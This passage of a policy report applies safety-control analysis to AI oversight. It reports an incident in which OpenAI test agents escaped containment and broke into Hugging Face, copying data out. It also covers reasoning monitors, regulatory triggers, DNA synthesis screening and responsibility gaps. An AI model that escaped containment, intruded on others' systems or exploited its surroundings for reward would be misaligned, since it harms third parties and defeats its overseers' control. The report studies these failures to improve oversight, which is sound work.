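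OpenAI went public a day after it linked its agents to the attack, so nearly all the delay came before that point. A strict disclosure deadline would so have changed little, unlike in the Medicare case. The missing communication link was between OpenAI's own teams. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May. They treated the outage as a security problem, had it repaired and let the evaluations restart before anyone understood the cause.

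The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, disputes part of this history. It alleges that the company claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, whereas OpenAI's published accounts credit its own security team. The dates leave some room for confusion, since OpenAI knew about the attack by 17 July but, by its own account, did not know until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. If the victim had to raise the alarm, the internal feedback in OpenAI's control structure failed completely rather than arriving late.

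#### Safeguards that came only with release

OpenAI had better safeguards, but it ran the agents with reduced restrictions in this evaluation to measure the most they could do in cybersecurity. Customers normally get the AI model with standing instructions and software that help keep it within limits. In OpenAI's later tests using the same kind of evaluation, agents attacked infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

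Monitors that read the AI model's reasoning did not run on the evaluation either. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI refined its monitoring knowing what had happened, and staff had already decided not to act on one alert in June. But both results suggest that an analyst who looks only at released products will see AI models in their safest condition. The more useful hazard to analyze for this period is an AI model running with reduced safeguards where it can reach other people's systems.

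Anthropic has had this problem too. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and got into real organisations' systems. That is about one incident per 35,000 transcripts, so a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests is likely to see some. California's complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

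#### A failure of the AI model or of the company?

In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, made this incident the subject of its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. On the brief's summary page, the panel describes capable agents pursuing goals that conflicted with human intentions, with no human directing the individual steps. It gives no probability for a severe loss of control, but warns that stopping these agents does not show that people will be able to control more capable ones.

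Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical mystery about the AI model. They worry in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that this draws attention away from corporate liability, a well-tested remedy. Their criticism of the panel's emphasis is fair, but the panel did not ignore the company's part. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson". It also quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, who names three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it.

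A control structure that begins with training can include both explanations, the agents' training and the company's decisions. OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, which helps to explain why the controlled process behaved as it did. The company also chose the test environment, the safeguards and the response to alerts, which are control actions. An analysis that starts at release leaves out both the training and the test environment.

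### Where the law starts

The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before an AI model reaches the market. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office and secure their models, but The Next Web points out that these duties apply only once a model is on the market. OpenAI's research prototype was never on the market. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the intrusion and copied some private data into public view. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market in Europe, the duties could apply to its part in the incident but not to the prototype's larger part.

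The market trigger has exceptions. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the condition for presumed systemic risk, and it may learn this during training. A recital (an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the Act) suggests that a developer's internal use of a model can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or affects people's rights. The Act's voluntary Code of Practice goes further and commits signatories to assess and secure a model throughout its lifecycle, including during development. But the Code helps companies comply with duties under the Act, so its force is uncertain for a model that never enters the market.

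California's SB 53 applies at an earlier stage, requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Its weakness is its definition of an incident. The version Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 made theft of weights and loss of control reportable only if they led to death or injury. Developers also had to report an AI model that deceived them to get around their controls, if this materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. The July break-in injured nobody. It happened in an evaluation designed to measure hacking ability rather than deception, so lawyers could argue about whether the deception rule covers it.

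New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The bill that the legislature originally passed defined incidents more broadly than California's law. It included the theft or escape of model weights if this showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had occurred yet. Hochul and the legislature then agreed on amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

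The bills in Congress also differ on when oversight starts. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced AI model, which would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice permanent. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. Officials could also require a specified level of human oversight. Combined with the act's limits on capability growth, this requirement could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

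| Law or proposal | What starts the main duties | Could it reach a prototype that never leaves the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing an AI model on the European market | Mostly not |
| EU Code of Practice | Development of a model that the Act will cover | Uncertain |
| SB 53 | Internal use, release or a reportable incident | Yes, but with a narrow definition of an incident |
| RAISE Act | Release or a reportable incident | Depends on the definition of an incident |
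| MONITOR Act (bill) | Release | Not through the approval requirement |
| SAFE AI Act (bill) | Internal deployment, with possible limits on development | Yes |

Even a rule that starts at internal deployment can start too late. OpenAI's prototype broke out during training and testing, before any review for use by staff. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organisations (ARI, 2026) ask for more examination of AI models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Unless lawmakers define internal deployment to include tests, a developer could follow such a rule and still have the same accident. The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators might notice the danger anyway, because they would already be inside the company.

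General laws apply whether or not a model has been released. California is suing OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, seeking penalties and a court order. The order could require safeguards for future tests, but a lawsuit comes after harm has occurred, so it is a slow way to control a process that can go wrong in days.

### OpenAI's reviews between stages

Companies can set an earlier starting point for themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two starting points. An AI model with High capability in a dangerous field needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra became the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in September 2026. The prototype that broke into Hugging Face two months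 earlier was therefore below the level at which the framework requires safeguards during development.

Triggers based on measured capability have a more general problem, because someone has to test the model before the trigger can apply any safeguards. In July, the danger came from the test of whether the AI model was dangerous. A developer can avoid this by setting safeguards according to the capability it expects from a model's size and training, and relaxing them only after tests show that the model is weaker than expected.

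OpenAI now requires monitoring of the AI model's reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

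In November the company set out its whole approach in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It divides an AI model's life into research, use by employees and public release, and requires the model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises the controls:

- During research, models train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's own models try to break out of the test environments. If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.
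- Before employees use a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Staff may then use it with internet access and company systems.
- Before release, the company runs more tests and examines the alerts from internal use. Outside parties test the most capable models.

OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and the output also stops if the system that carries out such orders fails. This addresses the end of the control loop, but in the summer OpenAI lost most of its time earlier, while people decided what the signals meant. A rule OpenAI adopted in August is more relevant to that delay. After one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, such a rule would have put the burden of proof on whoever wanted the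 evaluation to continue, if the alert had ranked as severe.

The new controls have already been tested once in practice. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. Containment had failed again, but this time the feedback led the company to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

The developer still controls all of these gates. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders may reject its advice, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a plan for four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to assess the company's AI models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. An analyst working for Congress should draw these assessments as a feedback channel,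 and find out whether anyone outside the company receives a warning that its leaders ignore.

### AI models that may never come out

The starting point matters most if developers stop releasing their best AI models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some employees want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others think the companies should stop training new ones.

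Her sources are anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the gap in ability is partly visible from outside. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

Keeping such a model internal would prevent strangers from misusing it through an ordinary account. It would not protect against theft, and the developer's own use might grow, because a model that writes code and designs experiments is valuable even without customers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. If oversight begins at release, deciding never to release the most capable AI model removes it from oversight. Starting oversight at release might even reward a developer for keeping its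 work hidden.

### The case for starting late

Release is a useful trigger because it is a public event with a date, so a regulator can easily tell whether a developer met its duties in time. Training has no clear start date, because developers run many small experiments, combine the results and restart runs that fail.

An early start could also burden research that never threatens anyone. Suppose a developer runs 400 experiments a year and releases four AI models, and each outside review takes ten working days. Reviewing only the releases would take 40 working days a year, while reviewing every experiment would take 4,000, or about 18 full-time reviewers. Much of that effort would go into experiments that the developer soon abandons. Strict rules might even lead a developer to run fewer of the tests that reveal dangerous abilities.

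A company's training methods are among its most valuable secrets. Every outsider who sees them could leak them, and a rival or a foreign government could then use them.

These are good arguments against applying the full release requirements to every experiment, but not for leaving the early stages out. A regulator can use other clear triggers that developers already record, such as a planned amount of computing power, the first test with tools or the first day staff use the AI model for ordinary work. If only 20 of the 400 experiments meet such a trigger, reviewing them takes 200 working days, which is roughly one full-time job.

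The duties can also grow with each stage. During training and testing, a developer might have to secure the weights, monitor the agents, keep them away from other people's systems and report escapes. A detailed review could wait until internal deployment, and a public report until release. Secrets are easier to protect if inspectors work on the developer's premises or, as in California, receive confidential summaries.

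OpenAI would bear some of the burden of early rules, but it accepts the main reason for them. It writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing AI models internally grow as the models become more capable. The company paused some training for two weeks in August to strengthen its safeguards.

Where the oversight model should start still depends on who owns it. A developer controls every stage and has no reason to start later than training. Congress can also start there, since it can create duties and send inspectors. The Commission has to work mainly with AI models headed for the market. For other AI models, it should write down the interface assumption that a foreign laboratory may test a dangerous one without any European authority knowing. For a small state, everything before release is usually part of the environment.

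### Weights that nobody can take back

Where an oversight model should end depends on who holds the weights. After the July incident, OpenAI was able to deactivate and encrypt its research prototype and restrict researchers' access to it because the company still controlled the weights. Withdrawing a hosted AI model works in much the same way, though the developer must still guard or delete the stored weights, since a thief can steal a retired model as easily as a current one.

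A developer cannot recall copies of published weights that other people have downloaded, so the decision to publish is its last effective control action over those weights. The developer has to base that decision on feedback from earlier stages. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand.

An error in testing is therefore more serious when the developer plans to publish the weights. If a dangerous ability comes to light 30 days after release, a developer that hosts the AI model can close access that day, but one that published the weights no longer can. A developer that plans to publish should at least offer limited access first, with the weights still on its own servers, and publish only if that period produces no serious surprises. After publication, the analyst can keep the developer in the diagram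 as a source of warnings and corrections, but the AI model is now part of the environment, and protection depends on what other people can do to withstand it.

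## Society's own defences, such as DNA synthesis screening

An AI model with public weights may help someone plan an attack, but a plan alone does no harm. Making a dangerous virus, for example, also takes physical material such as DNA. Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send as text, then mail it to them. Some first check the customer and the sequence, a practice called synthesis screening.

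*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) dates screening to the late 2000s. In 2006, a supplier had sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer. Screening is therefore older than today's AI models, and it also protects against people who never use one.

### How screening controls an order

In control terms, the supplier is the controller and the flow of synthetic DNA to customers is the controlled process. The loop has four steps:

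1. An order arrives with a sequence and the customer's details.
2. The supplier checks that the customer is who it says it is and has a legitimate use for the DNA.
3. Software compares the sequence with a list of sequences of concern, meaning stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
4. The supplier fills the order, asks the customer for more information or refuses.

Vaccine researchers need DNA from the same pathogens that an attacker might want, so when an order matches a pathogen's sequence, the supplier should often question the customer rather than refuse the order. A supplier might fill an order it should have refused, or refuse a vaccine laboratory during an outbreak. It might take three weeks to resolve a query when the laboratory needs the DNA in three days. Or it might stop checking a regular customer and not notice when that company is sold.

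Someone also needs to check suppliers' screening. Until recently, the US government mostly accepted suppliers' own statements that they screened. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a new policy makes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) responsible for setting standards and verifying the organisations that do the screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* adds that NIST will maintain the list of sequences and test suppliers with simulated attacks. Flagged orders will go to federal authorities such as the FBI. These changes give the government feedback that self-reporting could not, but NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding".

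### What the law requires

| | Position in December 2026 | Who has to screen | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued in November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Suppliers that sell to federally funded life scientists | Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding |
| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Audits, and fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue |
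| United Kingdom | Guidance from 2024 | Nobody | None |

The White House issued the American policy on 5 November, 15 months after the deadline in President Trump's executive order. It requires anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory, and generally requires that they run only jobs authorised by a verified screener.

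The penalties apply to buyers. An institution can lose its funding at once and become ineligible for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers broke the rules. That gives universities a strong reason to comply, but a would-be attacker is unlikely to be using a federal grant. The policy stops such a person only if suppliers screen all their customers. NTI points out that suppliers don't have to do this, and that one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives an estimate that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

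Two bills would close this gap. The Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Commerce Secretary to require screening, according to Senator Cotton's office. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) lists the House bill as in committee since its introduction on 31 August. Both bills will lapse if the present Congress does not pass them before it ends in January 2027.

The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in December 2025. The text, posted by the Council of the EU, describes national screening rules as divergent or absent. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reported that health ministers held their first debate on the proposed regulation in June 2026. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* is voluntary. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported in August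 2026 that ministers were considering legislation, possibly by amending existing laws.

#### How many suppliers take part

Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids worldwide, just under 10%, have publicly identifiable screening. This count comes from IBBIS, a Geneva organisation that promotes screening, and is cited in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). The true share is probably higher, because some suppliers may screen without announcing it. The share of orders screened is probably higher still, since Mehta and Hopkins report that major suppliers commonly screened by 2024 while smaller ones were inconsistent. Even in China, which has no national rule, the large manufacturer BGI has joined an industry group whose members commit to screening.

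An average can also mislead, because an attacker doesn't choose a supplier at random. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would be caught about 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). But a buyer who knew which suppliers didn't screen could avoid the checks altogether. For this reason, Monrad and colleagues also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through.

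### Counting on a defence, or assuming that it fails

An AI developer cannot control DNA suppliers, so under the controllability rule they belong in the environment of the developer's oversight model. STPA's worst-case rule then requires the developer to assume that no supplier screens orders. Congress can bind American suppliers, so they belong inside the boundary of Congress's model. In that model, the developer may rely on screening to stop some of what its own safeguards miss, and a failure of screening becomes a hazard of the whole system.

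Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI model's safeguards fail in 10% of attempts to misuse it for biology, and that screening misses 20% of dangerous orders. If the two failures are independent, both happen in 2% of attempts (0.10 × 0.20).

The two defences may not be independent. A person skilled enough to get past the safeguards may also be better at deceiving a supplier, and progress in AI can weaken both defences at once. In 2025 a study in *Science* led by Microsoft researchers showed that screening software could miss some AI-designed proteins. Major suppliers updated their screening in response to such findings, as Zakaria and colleagues recount. If screening misses 60% of the attempts that pass the safeguards, both defences fail in 6% of attempts, three times as many as before.

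The last column below shows how good the safeguards would have to be to keep the joint failure rate at 2%:

| Assumption about screening | Share it misses after the safeguards fail | Attempts that pass both | Safeguard failure rate needed for 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the boundary, worst case | 100% | 10% | 2% |
| Inside, failures independent | 20% | 2% | 10% |
| Inside, failures linked | 60% | 6% | 3.3% |

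Testing screening alone would not show which of the last two rows is true. Suppose testers send a supplier the orders from 100 attempts, ten of which had passed the AI safeguards. Screening might miss six of those ten and 14 of the other 90. The testers would report a miss rate of 20%, the same as in the independent case, even though screening had missed most of the orders that passed the AI safeguards. To tell the two cases apart, they would need to test both defences together, which requires cooperation between AI developers and DNA suppliers.

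The worst-case assumption is a reasonable starting point for a developer, although it seems too pessimistic given that many large suppliers do screen. The developer can't see whether screening is getting better or worse, and can't stop an attacker from choosing the weakest supplier. Under this assumption, the developer needs safeguards that fail a fifth as often as in the independent case. Stricter safeguards also turn away more honest biologists, although vetting users can let some of them through.

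An analyst who leaves suppliers outside the boundary, and so assumes that screening doesn't exist, also has no reason to recommend improving it. With suppliers inside, the analyst can list hazards such as "a dangerous order goes through because the AI developer and the DNA supplier each rely on the other to stop it". The groups that tested the rocket's flight software before the Milstar launch made the same mistake. The analyst can also look for missing feedback. If the FBI received a flagged order that someone had prepared with an AI model's help, the model's developer could learn that a safeguard had failed, but only if somebody told them about the order.

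A developer can take a middle course by writing an interface assumption that includes a number and a date. For example, it might give screening no credit until NIST has verified the first screeners, and then assume that screening misses three times as many orders as the tests suggest. It should return to the worst case if NIST's funding for the tests runs out. Its assumption about Congress also needs a date, because a diagram for December 2026 can't rely on rules that take full effect in October 2027.

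National borders limit what even a legislature can include. The Star notes that British rules can achieve only so much unless Britain coordinates them with the other major centres of gene synthesis. The United States has more influence because it makes 30–40% of worldwide purchases of synthetic DNA, by Mehta and Hopkins's estimate. They think American requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, since foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep their American customers. The estimate of half fits a law covering the whole American market better than the present policy, which covers only federally funded buyers.

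### Repairing software and cryptography

Society can also remove the weaknesses that an attacker would exploit. Software owners do this when they install patches, but somebody first has to find the flaw and tell them. AI developers now often find these flaws.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies said they had told the US government first and that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are not affected. Both companies plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027. The Record (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption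 threat*, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery after a briefing from the US.

In an oversight model that includes these defenders, the warning is a control action, and it can be unsafe in each of STPA's four ways. A developer could say nothing, publish so much that attackers can use the weakness before anyone has repaired it, warn defenders too late, or stop after one warning while they still need help with the repair. Anthropic and OpenAI guarded against publishing too much by naming no algorithms and withholding their methods. The drawback is that a bank reading the statement learns that it should switch to the new standards, but not which of its systems to change first.

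Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. The Chinese developer Zhipu's open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview's cyberattack abilities after about five months. A similar lag here would end in early May 2027, before the deadline Anthropic and OpenAI have set for their own switch. Finding weaknesses in cryptography is a different ability, so the real lag could be much shorter or longer. Many organisations will also switch more slowly than these two companies, which knew about the problem first. If the weaknesses let an attacker read encrypted messages, switching later won't protect messages already recorded.

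A developer that treated banks and governments as a fixed environment would assume that they never repair anything. It would then have good reason to keep its discovery secret but no reason to warn them. The worst-case rule works badly here if applied too literally, because a warning can change the condition the developer assumes under the rule. The developer should still plan for defenders who ignore the warning.

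### Who pays for adaptation

Bernardi and colleagues (2024) made an influential case for such defences in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argued that limiting which AI models people build and share gets harder as the number of developers grows, and blocks good uses along with bad ones. They therefore proposed that society also reduce the expected harm from a given capability once it has spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner (2025) added that some time passes between the first AI model reaching a dangerous capability and cheap models having it too, and that governments can use that interval to prepare.

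Events since then support much of this argument. Nobody can take back model weights once they have been downloaded, and a government has little control over foreign developers, so society needs defences that work whatever the source of the attack. Many of these defences also help against threats that don't involve AI. DNA screening can stop an attacker who learned biology at university, and faster vaccine development helps against natural epidemics.

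A developer can earn money from an AI model while other people pay to protect themselves from it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer earns £50 million by releasing a model three months early, and that hospitals and banks spend an extra £80 million to repair their software in time. The early release leaves society £30 million worse off, but the developer still gains. If a law made the developer pay the £80 million, it would wait.

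It can be hard to tell who is paying for a defence such as Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million in the form of credits for computing and AI models, model access and technical support. Credits probably cost a company less than their stated value, so the taxpayer seems to be providing most of the actual money. The credits may also lead the lab to depend on the companies' products.

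AI developers have also asked for rules that another industry would have to follow. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening of DNA orders, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders of American DNA companies signed too, which makes the letter look less like an attempt to shift costs onto their industry. Companies that already screen compete with others that save money by not screening, and a law would end that disadvantage. It might also help them against smaller rivals. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies find compliance easier and could shape the rules in their own favour.

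Economic studies support screening. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, conditions on EU funding and procurement, and mandatory regulation. Zakaria and colleagues conclude from such studies in Britain and the EU that doing nothing would cost substantially more than screening. Several of them work for organisations that study, promote or provide screening, so they have an interest in that conclusion. Even if they are right, that doesn't settle whether DNA companies, their customers, taxpayers or AI developers should pay.

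Adaptation also protects some countries much better than others. Zakaria and colleagues describe interviews across 15 African countries in which researchers reported that their suppliers did little or no screening, largely because few of those countries had clear rules. A developer that counts on American screening when deciding to release an AI model worldwide is relying on a defence that many affected countries don't have.

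It would be unfair to charge AI developers the whole cost of defences that also protect against natural epidemics and attackers without AI. They could reasonably pay for the part that their models make necessary, such as testing whether screening recognises AI-designed sequences. Congress could charge developers of the most capable models a fee for this and give the money to NIST, whose tests now depend on whatever funding is available each year.

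## How boundary choices leave responsibility unassigned or misplaced

Charging AI developers for tests of DNA screening would settle who pays for one defence. But responsibility for a harm involves more than money, and "responsibility" has at least four meanings.

Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's appointment records. The developer that trained the agent, the manager who gave it access and the employee who approved the command all helped cause the loss. The duty to prevent it may have belonged to someone else, such as a head of IT who should have kept backups. The hospital's chief executive has to answer for it by explaining to patients what went wrong. A software vendor may be liable if its contract promised to cover such losses. One person can be responsible in all four ways, but being responsible in one way doesn't imply the others.

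*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) recounts that the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart drew up a similar list in 1968. It also distinguishes active responsibility, for preventing future harms, from passive responsibility, for harms that have already happened. STPA deals with active responsibility, but its results can also affect passive responsibility.

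### How a diagram creates duties

In STPA, analysts assign each safety constraint to a controller inside the system boundary. An organisation that adopts the analysis writes these constraints into job descriptions, procedures and contracts. After an accident, investigators compare what people did with what these documents required. The analysts assigned no constraints to actors outside the boundary, so investigators have no written duties to compare those actors' conduct with, even if those actors contributed heavily to the accident.

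The STPA diagram by Carlucci and colleagues places no constraints on executives. If executives halved the safety team's staff and the team then missed an alert, an investigator using the diagram would find that the team had broken a constraint but the executives had not. A court could still hold the executives liable under its own rules, but the analysis would have given nobody a reason to question the staff cuts beforehand.

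### Harms that nobody had both the duty and the means to prevent

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the traditional rule that the operator of a machine is responsible for the consequences of using it if it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The operating manual makes this rule fair because it describes what the machine will do, and so transfers control of the machine to the operator.

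That arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning while people use it. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this or warned of it in a manual. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over the lift to be responsible, and that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility. An AI model whose weights stay fixed after training raises a similar problem, because its developer can't list everything it will do.

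Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this describes only one of four gaps, the one in culpability. The second is in moral accountability, as when a doctor can't explain a diagnosis that an AI system suggested. The third is in public accountability, as when an agency can't explain a decision because a private contractor built the software. The fourth is in active responsibility. Engineers or managers may not realise they have a duty to prevent harm, or may lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Large organisations can produce such gaps even without machine learning.

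Some philosophers are less worried about responsibility gaps. Simpson and Müller, as discussed by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, argue that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* likewise argues that a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply to Simpson and Müller that standards of reasonable care are settled for bridges but still disputed for AI. Even if gaps in blame are sometimes acceptable, that doesn't justify having nobody work to prevent a hazard.

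An analyst can look for gaps in responsibility by checking whether someone has both the duty and the means to meet each safety constraint. Sometimes a party has the means but not the duty, perhaps because the analyst left it outside the boundary. A model owner with power over that party can then assign the duty. In other cases, nobody has the means. For downloaded weights, for instance, the duty has to apply earlier, to whoever decides to publish them.

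Gaps also arise when the means are spread across many people. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed and whether they did so knowingly and freely. He rejected the usual responses of blaming whoever is in charge or the whole group.

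In OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, for example, how much blame the staff deserve for letting the evaluation continue in June depends on what the alert told them. The leaders who allowed the restart in July have a better excuse, because they didn't know about the agents' message board. An analyst would treat that excuse as a finding, because apparently no one able to carry out the duty of sharing warnings between teams had been assigned it.

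### Owners who cannot do the job

An analyst can assign every constraint on paper by writing a name beside it, but the named person may then take the blame for something they could not have prevented. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

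One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot switched off and left the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up, which caused the aircraft to stall. The pilots needed to lower the nose, but the aircraft's systems made this hard to see. At extreme angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, as if he had made things worse. The two pilots were also moving their controls in opposite directions, and neither could feel what the other was doing.

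French investigators described a combination of causes, including the feedback from the aircraft's systems and the crew's training, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish traces part of the problem to where regulators draw the system boundary. They certify an autopilot as a piece of software, and it counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Certification doesn't cover failures in the interaction between pilot and software, so when one occurs, the pilot appears to be the only part that failed.

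The owner of a constraint is at risk of becoming a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little control over, if they lack the authority, information or time to meet that constraint. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had the authority and more than four minutes, but some of their information was misleading. Elish accepts that they should have known how to recover from a stall, so the blame they received was not entirely misplaced.

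Elish studies public blame rather than legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. Operators may be most exposed to blame in the first days after an accident, before investigators have had time to look further.

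### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary of its findings, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

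The car had two systems that might have braked in an emergency. Uber had designed its own system to leave emergency braking to the operator when a collision was unavoidable. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted automatic braking that switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Emergency braking therefore depended on Vasquez. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. According to the NTSB, Volvo's system would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

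If we apply the test only to the last few seconds, Vasquez is not a crumple zone. She had the authority to brake and a clear view of Herzberg, who was about 350 feet away when the system detected her. A car travelling at 45 mph needs roughly 200 feet to stop on a dry road, allowing a second and a half for the driver to react, so an attentive operator could probably have stopped in time.

But her job was to keep watching a machine that almost always works, which people do badly. Elish cites research showing that pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases. Uber also made the job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both tasks to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber's managers seldom checked the videos of its operators, though between April 2017 and February 2018 those checks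 caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. Uber had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

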